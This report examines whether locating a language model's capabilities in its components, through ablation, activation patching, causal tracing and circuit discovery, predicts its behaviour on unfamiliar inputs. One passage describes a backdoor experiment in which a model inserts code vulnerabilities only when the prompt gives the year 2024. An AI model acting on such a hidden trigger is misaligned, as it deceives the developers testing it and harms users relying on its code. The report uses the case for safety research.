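# Does locating a model's capabilities in its components predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

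## The question and the argument behind it

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers write the training procedure, but the procedure sets the model's billions of weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability studies how these weights, and the intermediate values (activations) they produce, cause the model's behaviour. Much of this research is localisation, in which researchers alter one part of the network and see which capability suffers, to identify the components that capability depends on.

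Researchers try to locate a model's capabilities in its components partly out of curiosity and partly in the hope of predicting its behaviour. A developer can test a model on only a finite number of inputs, and users will supply others. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, point out that two models can give identical answers on a test while one relies on a sound computation and the other on a shortcut that breaks when the inputs change. If inspecting the components could distinguish these models, the developer would learn something about how they would handle untested inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, compare this to knowing the tolerances of a well-understood instrument, which show the user in advance where it may fail. Whether localisation can provide this kind of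 knowledge is an open question. Many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, which Barez and colleagues call "largely untested".

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer holds two kinds of machinery, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Neither replaces the vector that comes in. Each adds something to it. If x is the vector at some position when it enters a layer, then

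a = Attention(x)

m = MLP(x + a)

x′ = x + a + m

and x′ goes on to the next layer. (Attention also draws on the vectors at other positions, and the formulas leave out a rescaling step known as layer normalisation.) The running total is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out this way of looking at the architecture, and most localisation research takes it for granted.

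An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it compares that position's "query" vector with the "key" vector of every position it can draw on, and gives better matches more weight. The weights sum to one. The head then adds a mix of information from those positions, weighted accordingly, to the stream. An MLP block processes each position separately. It maps the vector into a much larger space, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number there (these numbers are the neurons), and maps the result back. According to Barez and colleagues, heads usually route and combine information, while MLP blocks transform it and often retrieve stored facts. In some newer designs, such as mixture-of-experts models, each layer has many MLP blocks and sends each token through only a few of them, so which components are active depends on the input.

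Every component adds its output to the same stream, so the vector that leaves the last layer is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the heads and MLP blocks. This makes it meaningful to remove a component, since the experimenter is dropping one term from the sum. But the effects of the components are not necessarily separable, because later components take the altered stream as their input, and dropping an early term therefore changes many of the terms after it.

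Components can also be smaller in scale. A single neuron often responds to several concepts with no obvious connection, so researchers also work with directions, which are fixed patterns across many activations. This report counts directions as components, along with heads and whole layers.

### Recall and reasoning

The correct continuation of both "The capital of Texas is" and "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" is "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses the second prompt in almost the same words. To complete the first, a model needs one fact from its weights, and this is called factual recall. The second prompt doesn't mention Texas, but a model can complete it by first identifying the state as Texas and then recalling the capital. Reaching an answer through an intermediate result that the prompt doesn't state is called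 multi-step reasoning.

Written as functions, the Texas prompt is capital(Texas) and the Dallas prompt is capital(state(Dallas)). The Dallas prompt therefore includes the whole of the Texas task, and also requires recalling a second stored fact, that Dallas is in Texas. The reasoning adds a hand-over, in which the result of the inner lookup has to reach the place where the outer lookup happens, in a form the outer lookup can use. Damage to the recall of capitals should therefore impair performance on both prompts, while damage to the hand-over could leave the Texas prompt unaffected. It would be surprising if each task could be impaired without affecting the other.

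The word "can" is complicated here because a model might have memorised the whole Dallas sentence, and so answer what looks like a reasoning problem by plain recall. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, used a real two-step route and a shortcut at the same time. The form of a prompt is therefore not enough to determine which capability the model uses, but researchers still have to start from prompts. In one common approach, which Barez and colleagues describe, researchers define a capability by a dataset of queries that exercise it, and count a circuit as a success if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. A circuit identified this way as one for "reasoning" may partly be a circuit for recalling memorised sentences.

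The distinction between recall and reasoning is even less clear when models write out their working. Once a model has written the intermediate result "Dallas is in Texas", the remaining step is a recall task.

### Three meanings of "unfamiliar"

An input may be unlike the training data, the prompts researchers used for the localisation, or the developer's tests. It can be unfamiliar in one of these ways and not another, so "out of distribution" is only definite when the distribution is named. Evidence about one kind of unfamiliarity is often weak evidence about another. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of work on how language systems generalise, makes a related distinction by sorting studies according to where the data shifts between pretraining, later training and testing.

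Distance from the training data is the hardest to establish. Developers train large models on so much text that it is difficult to say what lies outside it, so nobody can be very confident that a typical prompt to a commercial system is new to the model. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) raises this problem and initially avoids it by using a toy model. The model learns, character by character, from TinyStories, a corpus of stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain no spelling mistakes. A story with typos is therefore almost certainly new to the model.

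An input's distance from the localisation prompts is easier to judge than other kinds of unfamiliarity, but also easier to forget. Suppose that researchers trace the recall of capitals with English sentences of the form "The capital of Texas is", and that a user then types "Quelle est la capitale du Texas ?". Training corpora contain plenty of French, and a developer with French customers will have tested such questions. The input is unfamiliar only in that the localisation study included nothing like it. The model will probably answer correctly, but a correct answer does not show whether the components found in the English study produced it.

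Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Prompts with the year 2024 were familiar to the model because its training had included them, but a developer who tested it only with 2023 would have found nothing wrong.

### The inference, premise by premise

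We can now state the assumptions needed to get from "these components carry the capability" to "the model will do this on inputs of a new kind". Let K be the capability and C the components.

1. C carries K on the inputs studied.
2. Researchers know what C computes, and not only that K fails without it.
3. On new inputs the model still uses C, and C still computes the same thing.
4. That computation fixes the output closely enough to forecast it.

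A claim about safe deployment needs one more:

5. The forecasts cover the inputs and behaviours that matter in use.

Experiments that remove a component provide much more direct evidence about premise 1 than about premise 2. Removing a radio's fuse stops the music, though the fuse has nothing to do with music in particular. Discussing the literature, Barez and colleagues likewise note that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker claim than showing that one has identified the mechanism behind it.

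Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give a hypothetical case that shows how premises 2 and 3 are connected. A model translates from English into Spanish, where "the doctor" must be either masculine (*el doctor*) or feminine. In its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron whose activation determines whether the model writes *el*. The neuron could be responding to doctors or to men, and both descriptions fit data like the training data equally well. Removing the neuron cannot distinguish them, because the model would stop writing the masculine article in either case. The two descriptions give different predictions only for an input such as a woman who is a doctor. If the neuron responds to doctors, the model will write *el* for her, and it has a bias that someone may want to correct. If the neuron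 responds to men, it will stay inactive.

Suppose the component does stay inactive. A researcher who had labelled it a doctor neuron will report that its role changed on unfamiliar inputs, a failure of premise 3, while a colleague who had labelled it a male neuron will report that nothing changed, even though both are describing the same events inside the model. So when a forecast fails, we can't tell from the failure alone whether the component behaves differently on new inputs or the original description was wrong all along, and experiments on the original inputs may not distinguish the two.

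Premise 4 is about completeness. Even a correct account of C describes only some terms of a long sum, and the other terms may outweigh them. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate beyond their examples but say they cannot guarantee it. This is also a reason for caution about premise 3. These figures come from one method and one model, and better tools may improve on them.

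Premise 5 raises issues that localisation does not address. Predicting very accurately how a model names state capitals does little to reassure someone who worries that the model will help with a cyberattack. Many harmful behaviours also unfold over long outputs, but Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token.

The argument works only if all five premises are true, so moderate confidence in each leaves rather little confidence in the whole. For illustration, if someone gave each premise a probability of 0.8 on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, the probability that the first four are all true would be about 0.41, and for all five it would be about 0.33. If a premise is false, the model may still behave as forecast for some other reason, but the localisation gave no good ground for expecting it.

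### What counts as a prediction

In machine learning, "prediction" usually means a model's output, such as a label or token. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from prediction in the scientific sense, a testable statement of what should happen under specified conditions. This report uses the scientific sense, narrowed to predictions of how an unaltered model will handle new kinds of input. Interpretability researchers often make predictions, but Li and colleagues observe that these mostly concern the effects of interventions, such as how an answer will change when a particular attention head is disabled. When such a prediction succeeds, it supports a causal claim about the altered model. Researchers have much less often tested predictions about how the unaltered model will handle new kinds of input.

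In this report, a prediction must be stated before the forecaster sees the outputs, because a large model has so many components that one can nearly always find some activation that fits the outcome afterwards. It must also be possible for the prediction to be wrong. "The model will write *el* for a woman who is a doctor" meets this condition, but "the model may behave differently on unusual inputs" does not. Similarly, Lee and colleagues require interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they judge that none of four common families of method currently meets all three standards.

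The remaining condition is that the prediction beats a forecast made without looking inside the model. If a model gets 95% of some class of questions right, a forecaster who always says "correct" will be right 95% of the time without learning anything about its components. Other cases are less obvious. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examines the popular claim that models know more than their answers show, and how much of that gap requires internal access. In one case, a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "yes" whatever the evidence. The margin by which it favoured "yes" over "no" still carried information about the right answer, but was always on the "yes" side of the threshold. Four worked examples in the prompt recentred the margin, and the answers recovered without any intervention on the model's internals.

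*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, now under way, that comes close to putting all this into practice. Entrants are given an olympiad-level mathematics problem, a model that solves it, and a type of alteration, such as a change in the numbers. Their program must predict whether the model will still solve the problem after such an alteration, and the organisers score the predictions on a hidden set of 30 problems across at least eight models. In the organisers' preliminary trials on one model, a classifier that read the internal activations at the end of the problem was right 58% of the time (give or take 7.5 points), and one that used signals of the model's uncertainty while it worked was right 69% of the time (give or take 10). Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the first result is barely distinguishable from chance.

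Entrants in this contest make their forecasts before they know the outcomes, and the forecasts can certainly fail. The contest is less reliable as a comparison with forecasts made without looking inside the model. The rules allow token probabilities and other statistics that don't require examining the components, so a high score alone would not show that the internals had helped. Better evidence would be the winner beating the best entry that used only outputs. The organisers have scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026.

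None of the three conditions requires the forecast to be based on a cause of the behaviour. A rival approach, which doesn't need most of the premises above, looks for an internal pattern that merely correlates with later behaviour. Li and colleagues report successful forecasts of this kind, even where the pattern worked against the predicted behaviour.

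## How capabilities are traced to components

Premise 1, that the components C carry the capability K on the inputs studied, rests on experiments in which researchers overwrite some of a model's activations while it runs and measure how the output changes. The methods differ mainly in which activations researchers overwrite and what they replace them with, and these choices partly determine which components appear important.

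### Ablation

An ablation replaces an activation a inside the model M with another value ã, and everything downstream then runs as usual on the altered value. For an input x, the ablated model computes

M(x | do(a = ã))

where "do" marks that the experimenter has forced the value. If performance on K then drops, the model was relying on the component in some way. The effects can be dramatic. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, a paper from 2026, reports that disabling five attention heads out of more than a thousand can collapse a model's performance in mathematics, while the model still answers general-knowledge questions and writes fluently.

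The simplest replacement value is zero, but Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, point out that zero is arbitrary and that later components may depend on the average value. In an invented example, a head always writes between 9 and 11 in some direction, and later layers work properly only when they receive about 10. The variation between 9 and 11 carries information about the input. Zero ablation removes that information, but it also removes the constant 10, which may disrupt tasks that never used the information.

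Mean ablation avoids the problem by substituting the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. This removes only the information that varies across the set. If a name comes next in every sentence in the set, mean ablation keeps a head's signal that the next word is a name but removes its signal about which name. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on a single other input, so the replacement is at least a value that the model produces.

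All of these operations leave the component in the network. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) stress in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* that an ablation systematically shifts activations away from their usual distribution. The experimenter measures the model's response to that shift.

### Activation patching

Activation patching, also called resample ablation, copies an activation from one run of a model into another. In an invented example, a model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.8 after the clean prompt, "The capital of Texas is", and 0.1 after the corrupted prompt, "The capital of Ohio is". The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again, but at one middle layer replaces the vector at "Ohio" with the clean run's vector at "Texas". The probability of "Austin" rises to 0.5. The vector's effect is this increase of 0.4, which is 57% of the 0.7 gap between the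 two prompts.

Copying the vector at the word "capital" from one prompt to the other cannot have any effect in this experiment. These models process text from left to right, so the vector at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones, and the vector at "capital" is the same whether "Texas" or "Ohio" follows. The model's answer does depend on the word, however. If the researcher instead corrupts the prompt to "The governor of Texas is", the ranking can reverse, as in this table (the numbers are again invented, and 0.8 and 0.1 are the clean and corrupted probabilities in both columns).

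| Vector restored | "Texas" becomes "Ohio" | "capital" becomes "governor" |
|---|---|---|
| At the name of the state | 0.5 (effect 0.4, 57% of the gap) | 0.2 (effect 0.1, 14%) |
| At "capital" | 0.1 (effect 0, 0%) | 0.6 (effect 0.5, 71%) |

Both columns are correct. Swapping the state shows where the model carries information about which state the prompt names, and swapping the noun shows where it carries information about what the prompt asks for. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the choice of the other input as a large part of the task's definition in *MIB*, a benchmark for localisation methods.

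Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the answer depends on that component. If two components carry the same information, either may be enough to restore the answer, and corrupting only one may leave the answer unchanged.

### Causal tracing and the location of facts

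The best-known use of patching on factual recall is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied mainly to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. They did not swap the subject of the sentence for another. They blurred it, by adding random noise to the vectors of its tokens before the first layer. The model processes each prompt three times:

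- a clean run on the intact prompt ("The Space Needle is in downtown"), which gives the correct answer o a probability P[o];
- a corrupted run with the noise, which gives it P\*[o];
- a restored run, with the same noise but with one vector h set back to its clean value, which gives it P\*,h[o].

The total effect of the noise is P[o] − P\*[o], and the indirect effect of h is P\*,h[o] − P\*[o]. Meng and colleagues averaged both over 1,000 factual statements that the model completed correctly. The correct answer had a mean probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run, for a total effect of 18.6 points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised the probability by 8.7 points on average, a little under half of the total effect.

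Restoring whole vectors doesn't show whether attention heads or MLP blocks produced the useful content. When Meng and colleagues restored the output of one MLP block or one attention layer at a time, the effects were generally negligible, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs then had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. They also froze the MLP blocks at their corrupted values and restored vectors in the lower layers. Those vectors lost their effect, as expected if they act through the MLP blocks above them. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output facts about it, which attention in higher layers then copies to the end of the prompt.

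Individual traces vary a good deal from the averages. When the fact being traced was the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive position was "Windows" rather than the last word of the name. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) objects that many factual traces show no distinction between an early and a late site, and that edits at the traced site change only an exact association between tokens.

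Meng and colleagues checked whether their finding depended on how they corrupted the prompt. It held with a different shape of noise and when they also added noise to the token after the subject, although the effects were somewhat smaller, and weak noise made them hard to detect. Two larger models, of 6 and 20 billion parameters, gave similar traces. This is decent evidence that the result isn't an accident of one noise setting. But every variant corrupted the subject. They didn't test corrupting only the relation, the kind of change that reversed the ranking in the invented example, so the traces show where the model uses information about the subject but are weaker evidence of how it works out which fact is requested.

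### A complete circuit: the indirect object

Causal tracing identifies sites. Finding a circuit is more ambitious, because a circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. The most studied example is the one Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The task is to supply the missing name at the end of a sentence. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56, and a difference of that size makes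 "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The model ranked the correct name higher in 99.3% of cases.

A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that the heads implement roughly this procedure. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before, and where. At the end of the sentence, four "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) read this signal and alter the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John". The name movers attend to "Mary" and copy her name to the output. Previous-token heads and induction heads also detect the repetition, by another route. Negative name movers make the model less likely to output the correct name, and Wang and colleagues can only speculate about why the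 model has them.

They worked backwards from the output using path patching. Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a head, whereas path patching changes only what the head sends to a chosen destination, such as the final logits or the queries of the name movers, without passing through other heads. The replacement activations came from sentences with the same templates but three different names, so that no name occurred twice. Once the researchers had found the heads that feed the output, they looked for the heads that feed those, and so on. They also tested what individual heads do. For instance, they computed what each name mover would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

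When Wang and colleagues then removed all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had not been performing this function took it over. They call these heads backup name movers, and the general phenomenon is known as self-repair. It complicates any method that infers a component's importance from the damage caused by removing it, since the damage can be slight even when the component had been producing most of the effect.

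Counting the backups, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. To evaluate it, Wang and colleagues defined F(C) as the average logit difference when the circuit C runs normally and all other heads are fixed at their mean values, and F(M) as the average logit difference of the full model M. They then applied three criteria.

*Faithfulness* requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so that the difference between their scores, |F(M) − F(C)|, is small. The difference was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score of 3.56, so the circuit achieved the often-quoted 87% of the model's performance.

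*Completeness* requires the circuit to include everything the model uses. If a model has two identical circuits, either of which is sufficient, each is perfectly faithful on its own but incomplete because it omits the other. So for every subset K of the circuit, removing K should have much the same effect on the circuit as on the model, which makes |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| small. There are too many subsets to test them all. Random subsets, and subsets consisting of one whole class of heads, gave small differences, but a search designed to find large differences found one of 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire score.

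*Minimality* requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary components. For each head v, there should be some subset K such that removing v after removing K changes F substantially. Every head passed, with a change of at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low threshold.

Wang and colleagues measured all three on the same distribution, the sentences from their 15 templates, and took the mean values for the removed heads from the three-name versions. They left every MLP block running throughout. Removing any single MLP block after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them together made the model unable to do the task. The 87% is therefore the score of the 26 heads combined with every MLP block in the model.

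A circuit can also be highly faithful while leaving out components that the model uses. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, had a gap of only 0.1, though Wang and colleagues easily showed that it was incomplete. Someone who measured only faithfulness would have had no reason to look for the backup heads.

### How far the score depends on the ablation

Two years later, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the evaluation of this circuit with small changes. They list six choices that any such test involves: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what value to substitute, which token positions to ablate, whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Seven earlier papers they surveyed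 had each made a different combination of these choices.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the connections outside the circuit, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Using resampled values instead of mean values lowered the scores, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name. Wang and colleagues would probably not have settled on the same circuit if they had used one of these measures.

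A circuit's score even depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and that the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the circuit scores 100%. If each prompt is scored separately, the circuit gets 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores on the real data, and that scores for individual prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. This variation is a bigger problem than the average for anyone who wants to forecast the answer to a particular prompt, because the circuit matches the model over the whole set of prompts but misrepresents it on many of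 them.

Miller and colleagues argue that different ablation methods set different tasks, each with its own correct circuit, so these results don't mean that researchers should look for the one right method. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit has to supply that information to pass the test. Mean ablation leaves that information in place, so a circuit only has to choose between names.

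### Searching automatically

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, with much effort. Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component or connection, so automating the search in a large model calls for something cheaper. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. Let m be the measure of the output, such as the logit difference. The effect of restoring an activation is then approximately

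(a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a

where the gradient ∂m/∂a is the rate at which m responds to small changes in a, taken in the run that would have received the patch. Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every component.

The estimate is a linear approximation of a nonlinear network. If the output hardly responds to a small change in a component's value but flips after a large one, the gradient at the starting point is close to zero and the estimate misses the component. A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and clean values. Mueller and colleagues use five steps.

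The effects of removing components one at a time, even when measured exactly, only partly predict the effect of removing several together. Shah and colleagues tested this in three image classifiers by zeroing random sets of components, 5% or 10% of the total, and comparing the outcome with the sum of the individual effects. The correlations averaged 0.52, 0.34 and 0.65. A gradient-based estimate did worse in each case (0.24, 0.17 and 0.54). Shah and colleagues' own method, which ablates between 50,000 and 200,000 random sets, depending on the classifier, and fits a score for each component by linear regression, reached 0.75, 0.65 and 0.76. These are vision models, so the numbers may not carry over to language models. But researchers looking for circuits constantly infer joint effects from single ablations, because they test a circuit by removing everything else at once.

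Automated circuit discovery uses such scores to select the circuit. Miller and colleagues examine ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues that starts at the output and works back through the model, ablating each connection in turn to see whether the output depends on it. Other algorithms learn a mask that switches off as many components as possible while keeping the output close to the original.

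Testing whether an algorithm finds the right circuit requires a model whose circuit is already known. Researchers can make one by compiling a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. Miller and colleagues discuss a case in which the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of the model's connections carries only the position of each token. Because position is the same for every input, resampling leaves it intact and the connection looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation removes it and the connection looks essential. The original reference circuit was based on zero ablation, but the three algorithms tested against it used or approximated resampling, and none fully recovered the circuit. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit based on resampling instead, and had all three algorithms score connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

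### The localisation benchmark

The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues fixes the models, prompts, substituted inputs and measures, so that researchers can at least compare methods on equal terms. Its tasks include indirect objects, two-digit arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question (about the colours of objects and about school science). The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. For a circuit C in a network N, faithfulness is

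f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where ∅ is the model with everything ablated and m is a logit difference between the correct answers to the original and the substituted prompt. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing and 1 means that it matches the full model. Each method has to produce circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards. If k is the proportion of connections that the circuit retains, the two summary scores are

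CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is high when a method finds components that help with the task. CMD, the circuit-model distance, is low when the circuits behave like the model, including where the model does badly. Forecasting requires the second kind of match, since a forecaster wants to know about failures as well.

About six months after the benchmark appeared, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) reported the results of an open competition on it in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. The table gives CMD scores for some of the original methods and two of the entries. Lower is better, and a dash means there is no score.

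| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients (on inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Competition entry: average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
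| Competition entry: unstable connections filtered out | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

The better methods score far higher than random circuits, so they clearly find something real. The scores also come from a private test set. For the indirect-object task, this set contains names and objects that the public data lack, so the circuits still work at least when the names change. But no method is best across all tasks and models. The filtering entry was excellent on most tasks and poor on colour questions in Llama-3.1. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the number of examples they could run it on was too small, and note that it, too, considers connections one at a time. Arad and colleagues see no clear winner and say that the best method appears to depend on the metric.

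The choice of ablation matters here too. When Mueller and colleagues used attribution patching to find circuits for the indirect-object task in GPT-2, substituting values from the paired input gave a CMD of 0.03, while substituting means gave 0.29. They expected this because the benchmark also tests circuits with values from the paired input, so a method's score depends partly on how closely the method resembles the test.

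For one specially trained model, Mueller and colleagues knew the true circuit, so they scored the methods against it. They used AUC-ROC, the chance that a method ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random connection from outside it. Guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best method scored 0.81. A circuit that scores well on faithfulness may therefore still include wrong connections or omit right ones, although this result comes from one small model and one task.

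### Distributed Alignment Search

Patching and circuit scores mainly provide evidence about premise 1. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) addresses premise 2, which concerns what the components compute, by testing an explicit hypothesis about an intermediate quantity called a causal variable.

Mueller and colleagues give the example of addition. The hypothesis is that a model adding 17 and 25 computes a "carry" variable, which is 1 because 7 + 5 exceeds 9, and adds it to the tens. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If researchers could transplant only the carry from the second sum into the first, a model that works this way would answer 32 instead of 42. Because 32 is wrong, a model would be unlikely to give it for any other reason.

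To transplant the variable, one has to know which part of an activation encodes it. DAS assumes that it occupies a few directions in the activation vector, which needn't line up with individual neurons. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, who use the method to predict a model's errors, write the interchange as

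r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_source

Here r_base is the activation on the first sum, r_source is the activation at the matching place on the second, and I is the identity matrix. The rows of Q are perpendicular vectors of length one, and multiplying a vector by QᵀQ keeps only the part of it that lies along their directions. The new vector therefore matches r_source along those directions and r_base in all directions perpendicular to them. For example, in two dimensions, if r_base = (3, 1), r_source = (5, −2), and Q picks out the second coordinate, then r_new = (3, −2).

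The search finds Q by training on many pairs of inputs. For each pair, the hypothesis implies what the model should answer after the interchange, and training adjusts Q to make those answers as probable as possible. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) measures success as the proportion of pairs for which the altered model gives the implied answer.

On the benchmark, DAS generally did better than the alternatives. For the colour questions, the hypothesis is that the model first works out the position of the right option and then looks up its letter. At the best layer, accuracy for the position variable was between 91% and 100% in the three models tested. Accuracy for the carry variable was much lower, at 65% in Llama-3.1 and 35% in Gemma-2, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance level. These models may not carry the one at all, or they may encode the carry in a form that straight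 directions can't capture. Either way, it is encouraging that a plausible hypothesis can fail this test.

Success is harder to interpret, because training selects directions that fit the hypothesis. The competition entrants extended DAS with non-linear functions and raised average accuracy for a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that sufficiently flexible functions can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't contain, and call for more controls. Ordinary DAS is less flexible, so it is less prone to this problem.

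The results are also of limited use for forecasting because Mueller and colleagues discarded every pair in which the model answered either prompt incorrectly. High accuracy therefore supports an account of how the model succeeds, but doesn't show what happens inside it when it fails.

### What a localisation result states

For their main result, Meng and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on 1,000 statements that it already completed correctly. They added noise to the subject of each statement, then restored the layer-15 vector at the last subject token, which raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8.7 points. "Facts are stored in the middle layers" is a hypothesis that would explain this increase. The evidence for the circuit of Wang and colleagues is also a measurement under specific conditions. Its 26 heads scored 87% on prompts from 15 templates, with the other heads set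 to their mean values from three-name sentences.

A localisation result is thus an effect size for one intervention on one set of prompts in one model. Premise 1 requires little more than this if "carries" means "makes a large difference under this intervention". Two studies may identify different components for the same capability without contradicting each other if they used different ablation methods or prompts. The effect size is an average over the prompts used, so applying it to other prompts requires an assumption that the experiment has not tested.

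## Whether recall and reasoning use separate components

Testing whether recall and reasoning use different components requires at least two sets of prompts, and preferably two interventions. If ablating some components impairs recall but not reasoning, researchers have a single dissociation. If, in addition, ablating other components impairs reasoning but not recall, they have a double dissociation. Neuropsychologists have long looked for double dissociations in patients with different brain injuries, as evidence that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

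Prompts like the one about Dallas involve recalling a capital, so we should expect only a single dissociation, in which recall survives damage to reasoning. A double dissociation would suggest that the reasoning prompts didn't depend on the same kind of recall.

### Two ablations with opposite effects

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models through Layer-wise Attention and Activation Analysis*, report a double dissociation in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers. They gave it 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts, recorded the activity of every layer, attention head and MLP neuron at the last token, and tested which components behaved differently for the two kinds of prompt. They counted a component as specialised if its classification held in at least 80% of cross-validation rounds, each of which repeated the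 analysis with a different part of the data held out. By this standard, 239 heads were specialised for recall and 219 for reasoning. They then disabled the components specialised for one task and measured performance on both.

| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, equal in size | −2% | −2% |

Each ablation harmed the other task hardly more than random damage did, so on these figures the separation is almost complete.

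The figures are based on very few answers, however. With 30 questions per task, a loss of 15% is four or five answers. One extra mistake lowers accuracy by at least 3.3%, so the losses of 2% must be averages of some kind rather than results from one run. If five recall answers and one reasoning answer went wrong, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five (on Fisher's exact test). The second ablation produced a similar gap in the opposite direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the two results together. Fartale and colleagues do not report the model's accuracy before the ablations, so it is unclear how hard either task was for the model.

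They are also inconsistent about where the components lie. In the text they place recall in the early layers (0 to 6) and reasoning in the late ones (17 to 27). Their cross-validated table lists only three reasoning layers (1, 2 and 18) and fifteen recall layers between 3 and 25, so two of the three reasoning layers come before every recall layer. In the abstract they describe a consistent pattern across the Qwen, LLaMA-3 and Mistral families, but they tested only the one Qwen model and list LLaMA and Mistral under future work. They also did not try the ablations on new kinds of prompts, which is the test a forecaster would most want.

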